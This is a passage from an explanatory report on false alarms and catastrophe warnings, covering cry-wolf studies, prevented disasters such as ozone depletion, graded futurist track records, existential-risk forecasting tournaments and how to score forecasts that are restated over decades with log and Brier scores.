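But Grace also sees that this defence could excuse too much, because a warner who never said that the danger was likely has "plausible deniability for arbitrarily many alarms". Grace proposes collecting detailed track records and scoring them, which works if the warner states a probability. By the rule of three, about 300 quiet outcomes in a row would discredit someone who gives a 1% chance with each alarm, and about 30 would discredit someone who gives 10%. No number of quiet outcomes can discredit someone who says only that the danger "could" happen, so listeners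 have good reason to give such warnings little weight from the start.

A warner and a listener may also have different amounts at stake. Suppose losing the flock would be 100 times as bad for the shepherd as raising an alarm, but only ten times as bad for each neighbour as getting out of bed. If there is a 5% chance of a wolf at each alarm, the shepherd is right to call, because 5% is more than 1 in 100, and the neighbours are right to stay at home, because it is less than 1 in 10. The neighbours might still come if the shepherd paid them, but arguments about the value of the flock would not change their decision.

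This objection is serious for public warnings, because the person who calls for a factory to close or a town to evacuate seldom pays for it, but it doesn't show that the warner is wrong about the probability. If warners state a probability, listeners can apply their own ratio of cost to loss, whereas a single yes-or-no alarm applies the same ratio to everyone. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* makes a related point about automatic earthquake alerts, which are useful only to people whom a missed alert harms more than a false one. It recommends low alert thresholds for users who tolerate many false alerts and higher ones for users who tolerate few.

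### Why people hold back from warning

The cost-loss rule leaves out damage to the warner's reputation. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) report ten studies with 5,342 participants, including members of the public in the United States and China, local policymakers, AI researchers and legal experts. They found that people are reluctant to warn of unlikely but large risks because they expect others to see them as alarmist and blame them for wasted resources.

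In one of the studies, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance that a virus would emerge within three years and kill millions. A vaccine would prevent all the harm and cost $10 billion. Even if the virus would have killed only two million people, the vaccine would cost an average of $100,000 per life saved, so a warning was easy to justify. Participants rated their willingness to warn on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.25 if they could remain anonymous and 4.56 if they had to warn publicly. These were imagined decisions, and on average participants were still inclined to warn publicly. But reluctance to do so would matter most when only one or two people know of a danger. Caviola and colleagues found that reluctance was greater when the warner was alone or when there was little objective evidence. They suggest letting experts warn anonymously.

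The expectation of blame is realistic. In another of the studies, judges and lawyers considered a warning less justified if no disaster followed, even though the warner had known the same in both cases. In the long run, however, the public may judge a failure to warn more harshly than a false alarm. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, people later judged the evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière in 1976 and 1977 to have been justified, although no eruption followed. Failures to warn before the eruptions of Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 brought lasting criticism.

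If careful people keep quiet about a 5% risk, the public will hear mostly from people who don't mind being wrong. Public warnings would then be less reliable on average than private worries, which would help explain why audiences have learned to discount alarms.

### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Most of the evidence on how people react to false alarms comes from weather warnings. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment from LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). Students faced the road manager's problem, deciding on each of 60 nights whether to salt the roads. Most of them got advice from a computer program, which recommended salting when the chance of freezing was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the version. The analysis covered 354 students.

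The compliance score in the table compares the students' decisions with those of a group that received no advice. A score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference on average. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Program advised salting at | False alarms, as a share of advice to salt | Freezing nights missed | Compliance score | Trust, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 68% (38 of 56) | 0 | 1.05 | 2.33 |
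| **20%** | 64% (29 of 45) | 2 | 1.16 | 2.63 |
| **30%** | 60% (18 of 30) | 6 | 1.17 | 2.74 |
| **40%** | 53% (8 of 15) | 11 | 1.00 | 2.76 |

Students with the highest false alarm rate, 68%, followed the advice less than those at 64%. But cutting false alarms further, to 60%, made no significant difference, and at 53%, compliance disappeared, possibly because the program had missed so many freezes. The students at 68% were partly right to ignore the program, because it advised salting at a 10% chance of a freeze, and with these costs salting is worthwhile only above 20%.

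Telling students the chance of freezing worked better than reducing false alarms. Among students whose program advised salting at a 20% chance of freezing, the compliance score was 1.20 for those told the probability and 1.11 for those who weren't. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar result from a game in which players could pay to avoid a possible loss. Players were more likely to depart from their usual choice and take a precaution when given a probability than when given a flat recommendation, because the recommendation implied false certainty and so lost more influence after past errors. A flat recommendation was more effective at getting them to stay with their usual choice, and combining the two gave most of the benefits of both.

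A larger experiment found a small but lasting effect. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), 2,000 people in Britain played ten "seasons", each time saying how many of their 500 points they would pay for protection against extreme weather. For the first nine seasons, one group received forecasts that often exaggerated the risk, so about 57% of its warnings were false alarms, compared with about 28% in a group with accurate forecasts. In the tenth season both groups received accurate forecasts. When these contained a warning, the group that had seen more false alarms offered 305 points on average and the other offered 330, so doubling the share of false alarms lowered spending on protection by about 8%. False alarms in the first three seasons had about as much effect as those in the last three.

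Lower trust was justified in that experiment, because the exaggerated forecasts gave risks of 60% to 85% when the true risks were 15% to 40%. In LeClerc's experiment, the program that recommended salting at a 20% risk gave the best possible advice, yet 64% of its alarms were false. The share of false alarms alone therefore doesn't show whether a warning system deserves less trust. A reviewer also needs the stated probabilities, or at least the costs the system was designed for.

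Whether false alarms lead to more deaths is harder to establish. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher. Simmons and Sutter also attribute a 4% to 11% reduction in deaths to a fall in the national share of false alarms.

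Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry-wolf effect on behaviour. They surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and matched their answers with the tornado warnings issued in their counties. On average, about 87% of the warnings in a participant's county had been false, but participants guessed 39%, and their guesses were unrelated to the true figures. The actual share of false warnings did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. Lim and colleagues contrast this with an earlier telephone survey of 804 people, in which people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to act.

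The two results are closer than they seem. About 30% of participants in the southeastern surveys lived in counties where every warning had been false, which left less variation in false-alarm rates to study, and people don't always remember or report accurately what they did. The casualty study uses data on actual deaths and injuries, but areas with many false alarms may differ in ways its controls didn't capture, such as how quickly people can reach shelter.

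Japanese studies of floods disagree too. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, found that areas with a larger share of false warnings had more deaths, injuries and property losses in the 2018 floods. They compared 127 municipalities but had false-alarm figures only for the four prefectures containing them, and those figures came from the 2018 floods themselves. Any other difference between the four prefectures could have produced the result. Watanabe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 997 people in Kyushu for *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* and found that those who believed false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi (2025), in *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, found no significant effect of that belief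 among 419 people in Chiba, near Tokyo.

The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect because chance, or something close to it, decided who received more false alarms. They suggest that false alarms modestly reduce people's response. None of these studies found anything close to the fable, in which the villagers end up ignoring the boy completely.

### Warnings that prevent the disaster

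Researchers can count false tornado alarms because a warning doesn't affect whether a tornado forms. Other warnings lead people to remove the danger itself, so if nothing happens, the warning may have worked.

Suppose a listener gives even odds to two theories. One says that a disaster is 90% likely if nobody acts, and the other says that there is no danger. People then take precautions that would prevent the disaster 95% of the time. If the danger is real, the chance of a quiet outcome is 95.5%, compared with 100% if it isn't. After a quiet outcome, the listener should still see a 48.8% chance that the danger was real. If nobody had taken precautions, a quiet outcome would have lowered that chance to 9%. When precautions are thorough, a quiet outcome is therefore almost no evidence about the warner, who should neither lose trust nor claim a success.

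The history of the ozone layer shows what other evidence can settle the question. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere, and that the chlorine would destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later agreed to phase CFCs out almost completely. Worldwide ozone loss never became severe.

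Three other observations count against calling the warning a false alarm based on that outcome alone. Part of the predicted damage, a large loss of ozone over Antarctica, happened before the precautions took effect. Research flights in 1987 found the least ozone where a reactive form of chlorine was most concentrated, as the theory implied. After people cut production, the amount of CFCs in the air, the supposed cause of the damage, stopped rising and began to decline. If CFCs had kept accumulating for decades while ozone stayed the same, the warning would have been wrong.

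A NASA-led simulation published in 2009 estimated that about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 if production of CFCs and similar gases had kept growing by 3% a year. This suggests what the treaty may have prevented, but it is weaker evidence than the measurements, because the simulation relies on the theory a sceptic would doubt.

The Y2K bug is harder to judge. It had a single date, and most large organisations had repaired their systems by then, so there was little early damage to show how bad the rest would be. A reviewer could compare organisations that prepared with those that did not, and could also look at tests from before the date. Engineers tested many programs by setting computer clocks forward. Records of how many unrepaired programs failed, and how seriously, would be more informative than the quiet first week of January.

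People who issue warnings can make it easier to tell a prevented catastrophe from a false alarm by giving two probabilities in advance, one for the catastrophe if nobody acts and one that allows for what people are likely to do. If people act, readers can score only the second.

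## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

The weight a forecast of catastrophe within fifty years deserves depends partly on whether anyone can predict that far ahead. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked for evidence in old forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He concluded that he could learn little from them, mostly because few forecasters had made predictions that a reviewer could grade fairly.

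### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Some old forecasts are easier to check than others. One from 1972 was that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and it reached about 370. Another, from 1964, was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

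Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to grade. A 1967 forecast was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over in 2000. Researchers commissioned by Muehlhauser found two sources for the true figure, but these disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 or over.

Few of the forecasters gave probabilities, which makes their results hard to judge. If half of someone's forecasts came true, that is a good result if they were 50% confident in each one, but a poor result if they were 90% confident. Reviewers also seldom know how hard the forecasts were, because nobody at the time recorded what a simple method, such as extending the trend, would have predicted. Difficulty matters because someone can build a good record by forecasting only what is nearly certain.

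The forecasters often had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the organisers nor the funders of even the best-known exercises ever went back to check the results. People rarely competed on the same questions, and organisers did not assign methods at random, so a reviewer who finds one forecaster more accurate than another can't say why. It is also unclear how much the old records apply to present-day forecasters, who may have been trained in calibration and can learn from earlier mistakes.

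### Two verdicts on the futurists

Because so much depends on the reviewer's judgement, two people can examine similar records and disagree completely. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky asks whether to take long-range forecasts about AI seriously. He had the firm Arb Research grade predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for having predicted well. Arb collected 475 files of their non-fiction, about a third of what they wrote, and looked for predictions about technology. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

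| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting the ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asimov** | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| **Clarke** | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| **Heinlein** | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thought Asimov's record impressive because many of his correct predictions were far from obvious. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their telephone screens. He also wrongly expected vehicles that hovered a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right, and some of his successes were easy, such as predicting that there would be no time travel.

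Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Among those with enough clear predictions to score, Patrick Dixon did best, with 10% correct, and Michio Kaku had 3% correct. Luu found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was right on 4 of 59 predictions, or 7%, on the list that his supporters use to credit him with 86% accuracy.

Luu accused Karnofsky of counting near misses as correct. Luu also argued that some of the predictions Arb marked as right only said that something "may well" happen, which no outcome could contradict. Most of the writers' predictions had no date, which made them much easier to get right, and Arb filled in the average for the same author.

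They also disagreed about Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, which volunteers from the online forum LessWrong had rated from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky took the results to mean that 12% of the predictions were true. Luu replied that this figure pooled all the ratings even though volunteers had skipped questions, and that only 3 of the 105 predictions had an average rating that rounded to "true". A LessWrong reader did a recount for *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* and got 3, 6, 8 or 14 true predictions, depending on how the ratings were combined. For the prediction that cochlear implants would be effective and widely used, the most common rating was "true" but the average was about 2.5, because raters understood the prediction differently.

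The same reader objected to grading every miss alike. Someone who predicts an unlikely event for 2010 and sees it happen in 2011 is wrong in a different way from someone whose event never happens. This is fair, but when the event is a recurring disaster, accepting near misses makes it easier to be right by chance. If a crisis has a 5% chance of happening each year, allowing a year either side of the predicted date raises the chance of a hit from 5% to 14%. A reviewer therefore has to set the allowed margin before looking at the outcomes.

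Neither percentage settles whether futurists are good forecasters, because Karnofsky and Luu graded different people by different rules, and Arb's ratings of difficulty came from people who already knew what had happened. People can also draw different conclusions from the same percentage. Richard Albright had eight experts independently rate the 100 technology forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000*, and they judged about 45% accurate (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Muehlhauser took Kahn and Wiener to be 90% to 95% confident and called them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky accepted that but thought 45% was respectable for interesting predictions. Both judgments can be right, because forecasters can pick out likely developments better than chance and still exaggerate how likely they are.

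The best record in Luu's survey belongs to the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his public bets. Caplan mostly bets against people who expect dramatic change. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won by a month, as Britain left on 31 January 2020. Betting against dramatic change is a good check on exaggerated claims, but it will almost never predict a catastrophe.

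Pessimists did no better in Luu's less formal look at their work. They made the same mistakes as optimists, such as expecting one large trend to decide everything. Paul Ehrlich, who had moved the dates in *The Population Bomb*, later denied ever making predictions.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

Tetlock and colleagues avoided many of these problems by using forecasts with stated probabilities and fixed dates, and by having several people answer the same questions. Thirteen people gave forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each country on a list would openly declare itself a nuclear power, with a test to prove it, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change or regions would break away.

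The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. Five of the 42 questions about nuclear weapons over 25 years had the answer yes, a base rate of 12%. For questions about borders, the base rate was 23%, or nine out of 40. The researchers had left out countries such as Iceland, since including obvious cases would have lowered the base rates and made everyone look accurate.

People counted as experts if they had studied the subject professionally. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group were experts on nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. Nine of the 1997 group were experts on borders. The table gives average Brier scores over all three periods. Lower scores are better.

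| Subject | Always forecasting no change | Always forecasting the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear proliferation** | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| **Borders and secession** | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.092 | 0.097 |

Both groups beat the simple methods, although the base-rate method had the advantage of using frequencies that nobody could have known in advance. Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because building a bomb depends on engineering, which experts understand well, while political science has fewer reliable rules about when borders will move. Accuracy also fell the further ahead the forecasts looked. For borders, the Brier score of both groups rose from 0.06 at five years to 0.15 at 25 years, close to the 0.17 for always forecasting the base rate.

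The researchers also report a "false positive rate" of 23% for proliferation experts and 45% for non-experts. The term usually means the share of cases where nothing happened in which someone raised an alarm, but here it means the share of forecasts above 50% that failed. The experts made 66 such forecasts and 15 failed, while the non-experts made 83 and 37 failed, so their success ratios were 77% and 55%.

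The experts did better because they were much better at picking the right countries, while raising false alarms about as often as the non-experts. In the same counts, when a country did declare itself a nuclear power, 68% of the experts' forecasts were above 50%, compared with 29% of the non-experts'. When no country did, both groups gave a probability above 50% about 2% of the time.

One of the experts explained in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues chose this explanation after the tests, but they say the pattern of forecasts suggests most of the experts reasoned the same way.

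The evidence for expertise is still thin, because every success depended on India, Pakistan and North Korea, which accounted for all ten yes answers. Pakistan's nuclear tests alone made the answer yes for five questions, since the researchers asked about three periods on two occasions. Yet the statistical comparison of experts with non-experts treated 126 combinations of country and period as if they were separate tests. A sceptic could add that the researchers, as they admit, deliberately chose subjects that change slowly.

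Tetlock and colleagues' projections beyond 25 years deserve less weight. They fitted a curve to the rising errors and extended it to 100 years, where proliferation experts would still easily beat someone who says 50% every time. But 50% is an easy benchmark to beat for rare events. Always saying 0% would also beat it if fewer than a quarter of the events happened.

### Whether longer periods got higher probabilities

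Each forecaster gave a figure for 5, 10 and 25 years, so Tetlock and colleagues could check whether the figures were consistent. If the risk is constant, a 20% chance over five years compounds to 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Someone who simply adds would give 40% and 100%. On average, the forecasts for 10 and 25 years were 8 percentage points from the compounded figures and 10 points from the sums.

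This is weaker evidence about how well people understand probability than it seems. The answer sheet offered only steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of the answers were zero. Under either method, a five-year forecast of zero gives zero for longer periods, so many of the cases can't be used to distinguish the two methods. Proliferation experts' answers came closest to the compounding formula, and these experts were also the more accurate forecasters of proliferation.

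An accurate 25-year forecast does not prove that the forecaster reasoned well. Someone who starts with too high a figure and then raises it too little can end up close to the truth because the two errors cancel out.

### Nuclear war, and the ranking that reverses

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation experts | Everyone else |
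|---|---|---|
| **10 years** | 5% | 13% |
| **25 years** | 11% | 18% |
| **50 years** | 29% | 30% |
| **100 years** | 40% | 42% |

The experts' 25-year forecasts amount to about 0.5% a year and the others' to about 0.8%, close to the 0.6% to 1.2% that simple rules give for the period since Nagasaki. With 11 experts and 23 others, the gap between the groups could easily be due to chance.

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the experts, who had given lower probabilities, scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then calculated what the scores would have been if a nuclear war had broken out. Lower scores are better in both parts of the table, which averages the forecasts for 10 and 25 years.

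| Course of events | Brier score, experts | Brier score, others | Log score, experts | Log score, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No war (what happened)** | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| **War between 1997 and 2007** | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| **War between 2007 and 2022** | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

The experts would have scored worse in either imagined war. When everyone forecasts the same single event, whoever gave it the lowest probability scores best if it doesn't happen and worst if it does. The experts were therefore ahead in 2022 because the event had not happened, and their lead is almost no evidence of which group had judged the risk better.

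The experts gave an 89% chance of 25 years without a war and the others gave 82%, so the outcome favours the experts by only 1.09 to 1. A war would have favoured the others by about 1.6 to 1.

The same problem affects every record that covers only years without a catastrophe. Someone who said in 1997 that nuclear war was impossible would now have the best score. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the log score for catastrophes because it gives forecasters more reason to take small risks seriously, but it doesn't change the ranking while no catastrophe has happened. In the first row of the table, the log score ranks the two groups the same way the Brier score does.

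Comparisons between forecasters are less sensitive to a changed outcome when some of the forecast events have happened. When Tetlock and colleagues imagined that Iran had also become a nuclear power, the proliferation experts' lead grew slightly, because they had worried about Iran more than the others had. They kept most of their lead even in an imagined arms race across the Middle East, whereas a changed outcome would have reversed the lead on nuclear war.

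### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to forecast catastrophes themselves ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on questions that resolve within about two years. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuading each other.

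According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the typical expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave 9%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

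Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so when no result would embarrass them for decades. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme long-term forecasts but not extreme short-term ones. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

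Two features of the tournament make the gap harder to interpret. The experts were not typical of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about human extinction is common. Estimates can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave risks of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Nobody has shown that experts or superforecasters are as easily swayed, but a difference that large makes it unwise to treat any of these long-range figures as precise.

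### What the first 38 answers showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that the institute could score by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Both methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" method, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

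Always predicting "no change" would miss every disaster, so its accuracy does not make it a good guide to catastrophe. It is usually right because large changes are rare, just as a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been more accurate than John Finley in 1884.

Participants did worst on progress in AI, which was much faster than most of them expected. The table gives the average probabilities they assigned to what happened. The first three rows cover tests of mathematics, general academic knowledge and reading comprehension.

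| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Score reached on MATH** | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| **Score reached on MMLU** | 7.2% | 25% |
| **Score reached on QuALITY** | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025** | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes all reflect the same rapid improvement in AI, so they are closer to one surprise than four, and would favour the experts by perhaps 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. If they had been independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The experts were also wrong in the sense that they gave each outcome less than a 50% chance.

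The experts did not have the same advantage on clean energy. The typical expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the typical superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. On both subjects the experts predicted faster change than the superforecasters did. They were more accurate where change was fast and less accurate where it was slow, so their advantage where change was fast may reflect a general expectation of change as much as better knowledge.

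The institute had hoped that accuracy on early questions would show whose long-range forecasts to believe. But the correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This may be because the early questions did not address what the two sides disagree about. Someone who expects slow progress in AI, for example, may still think the eventual result will be dangerous.

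The next questions will be resolved in 2030, and they won't settle the main disagreement either. If the risk of catastrophe is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the typical expert's 20% is about 0.3% a year and the typical superforecaster's 9% is about 0.1%. Eight years without a catastrophe would then favour the superforecasters' estimate by only about 1.01 to 1. Questions about how AI and the climate develop may be more informative. Other checks, such as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, cover forecasts for a single year, so they help little in judging accuracy over decades.

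### Climate models

Physical models can do much better over long periods when the process they describe obeys known laws. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Zeke Hausfather, Henri Drake and colleagues, compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten matched the observations within the margin of uncertainty.

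A climate projection combines a forecast of how much carbon dioxide and other gases people will release with a physical forecast of how much a given quantity of those gases will warm the planet. Hausfather and colleagues tested the physical forecast separately by comparing the warming with the actual change in heat-trapping gases and other influences. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

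The climate scientist James Hansen's central projection from 1988 overestimated the rate of warming, largely because he assumed that the air would contain more methane and chlorofluorocarbons than it did. Governments had agreed only the year before to cut chlorofluorocarbons, which also trap heat. His estimate of how the planet responds to such gases was much more accurate.

This is more impressive than matching an established trend. The world had hardly warmed in the three decades before 1970, so anyone extending the trend then would have expected little warming. The modellers used physics to predict a change of direction, and forecasters of catastrophe usually claim to predict such changes too.

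The adjustment is legitimate because scientists measure the gases separately from the temperature, and the equations fix how the gases affect it. Forecasters of war or financial collapse have no such equations. If someone predicts a crash and then explains that interest rates moved unexpectedly, no accepted law gives the size of the correction, so that kind of explanation can excuse almost any failed forecast.

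The test also covers only average temperature, which changes gradually. It does not support the predictions of climate apocalypse that Rode and Fischbeck collected. A model that predicts warming accurately does not give a date for a famine or a collapse of governments, so anyone who adds a date is relying on another forecast, about how people will cope.

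## How to score a catastrophe forecast that is restated over decades

Forecasters of war or financial collapse have no physical equations for correcting their forecasts, so a reviewer can only score what they said against what happened. This is difficult when someone has repeated a warning for 25 years, because the restatements overlap, the wording changes, and the event happens once or not at all.

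1. Write down the event, the threshold of severity, the time window and the probability when the forecaster states them. If the forecaster says only "likely", ask for a number.
2. Keep every restatement with its date, including any that the forecaster no longer mentions.
3. Convert each window into an annual hazard, the chance that the event happens this year if it hasn't happened yet.
4. Score every year, quiet ones included, using the latest forecast made by that January. If the forecaster falls silent, the last forecast stays in force until its window closes.
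5. Score a base-rate forecaster over the same years, and fix the base rate before looking at the record.
6. Count one event once. A crisis that makes ten overlapping forecasts come true is one success, and later years of the same crisis don't count as new cases.

### From a window to an annual hazard

The conversion reverses the compounding formula. If P is the stated probability and N is the number of years in the window, the annual hazard h is:

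h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)

A forecaster who gives a disaster an 80% chance of happening within 20 years gives a 20% chance that it won't. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through any one year without the disaster is the twentieth root of 0.2, or 92.3%. The hazard, or the chance that the disaster happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already, is therefore 7.7%.

| Forecast | Annual hazard |
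|---|---|
| **10% within 50 years** | 0.2% |
| **50% within 10 years** | 6.7% |
| **80% within 20 years** | 7.7% |
| **90% within 20 years** | 11% |
| **90% within two years** | 68% |

The conversion assumes the hazard is the same in every year of the window. A forecaster who thinks the danger is growing can avoid this assumption by giving a figure for each year.

The implied hazard also depends on whether the deadline moves. Someone who says every January that there is an 80% chance of a disaster "within 20 years" keeps the hazard at 7.7% a year. Someone who said in 2000 that the chance of a disaster by the end of 2019 was 80%, and still said so in 2010, had raised the hazard to 15% a year. By 2018 the same forecast implied 55% a year. If the hazard had stayed at 7.7%, the 2010 forecast should have been a 55% chance over the remaining ten years. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems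 With Current Forecasting Platforms*, use the same formula to show how a forecast should shrink as a deadline approaches. In their example, a forecast of 66% that Thailand's prime minister would leave office within 182 days should have fallen to about 42% halfway through if he was still in office.

### A worked example, 2000 to 2024

Suppose that every January from 2000, a patient pessimist gives a crisis an 80% chance of happening within 20 years, and an urgent pessimist gives it a 90% chance of happening within two years. The base rate is 5% a year, and the crisis comes in 2024, after 24 years without one. The table shows the sum of each forecaster's yearly scores, where lower is better.

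| Forecaster | Annual hazard | Total log score | Total Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base rate** | 5% | 4.23 | 0.963 |
| **Patient pessimist** | 7.7% | 4.49 | 0.995 |
| **Urgent pessimist** | 68% | 28.0 | 11.321 |
| **Optimist** | 0.1% | 6.93 | 0.998 |
| **"Never"** | 0% | Infinite | 1.000 |

The patient pessimist's log score is the sum of 24 penalties of about 0.08 for the quiet years, which total 1.93, and one of 2.56 for the crisis. The base-rate forecaster's penalties are smaller for the quiet years (1.23 in total) and larger for the crisis (3.00). The base-rate forecaster's overall total is lower by 0.26, so the evidence favours the base rate by e^0.26, or 1.3 to 1.

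This evidence is very weak, and an earlier crisis would not have helped much. If the crisis had come in 2014 or before, the patient pessimist would have scored better than the base rate, but by at most 1.5 to 1, even with a crisis in the first year. If no crisis had come by the end of 2024, the evidence would favour the base rate by 2.1 to 1. So no single crisis could have shown whether this pessimist was right. If the true rate is 5%, the record would have to run for about 500 years before the odds against the pessimist typically reached 20 to 1. A reviewer could reach those odds sooner by asking for the same forecast for 20 countries over 25 years, but the gain would be smaller than the number of countries suggests, because countries often have crises together.

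The record does refute the urgent pessimist. Each quiet year divides the odds in this forecaster's favour by three, so after three years the odds were already 27 to 1 against. The crisis multiplied the odds in favour by 14, which offset fewer than three of the 24 quiet years. The final odds are about 20 billion to 1 in favour of the base rate.

Counting each restatement as a separate forecast would make the patient pessimist look perfectly calibrated. The five forecasts made from 2000 to 2004 expired before the crisis, and the 20 made from 2005 to 2024 came true. That is a success rate of 80%, but all 20 successes come from the same crisis.

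Reviewers should also add up the yearly scores instead of averaging them over the years until the crisis. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a crisis is 5% a year, and the record ends with the first crisis. Under an average Brier score, the forecaster's best constant forecast is 16%, because when a crisis comes early, the crisis year makes up a large share of the average. Adding the scores removes this incentive to overstate the risk.

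Sempere and Lawsen found the same fault in the rule used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, which averages a forecaster's scores over the time a question stays open. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of a year and can't happen later. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 74% during those two weeks. They add that if the site had existed during the Cuban missile crisis and asked about a nuclear exchange within two years, the full distortion might have applied.

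### Log score or Brier score

The patient pessimist does better than the optimist on both scores, but by very different margins. On the Brier score, the optimist's forecast of 0.1% every year is only 0.003 worse than the pessimist's 7.7%, and "never" is only 0.002 worse than 0.1%. On the log score, the evidence favors the base rate over the optimist's forecast by 15 to 1, and "never" is ruled out altogether.

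Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, prefer the log score because a forecaster who calls an event impossible that then happens can recover under the Brier score, but never under the log score. Tetlock and colleagues also recommended the log score for forecasts of nuclear war.

Another advantage of the log score for restated forecasts is that splitting a quiet window into years doesn't change the total penalty. The patient pessimist's yearly forecasts add up to a penalty of 1.61 over 20 quiet years, the same as a single failed forecast of "80% within 20 years". Under the Brier score, the single forecast gets a penalty of 0.64 and the 20 yearly forecasts get a total of 0.12, so the result depends on how the reviewer divides the time.

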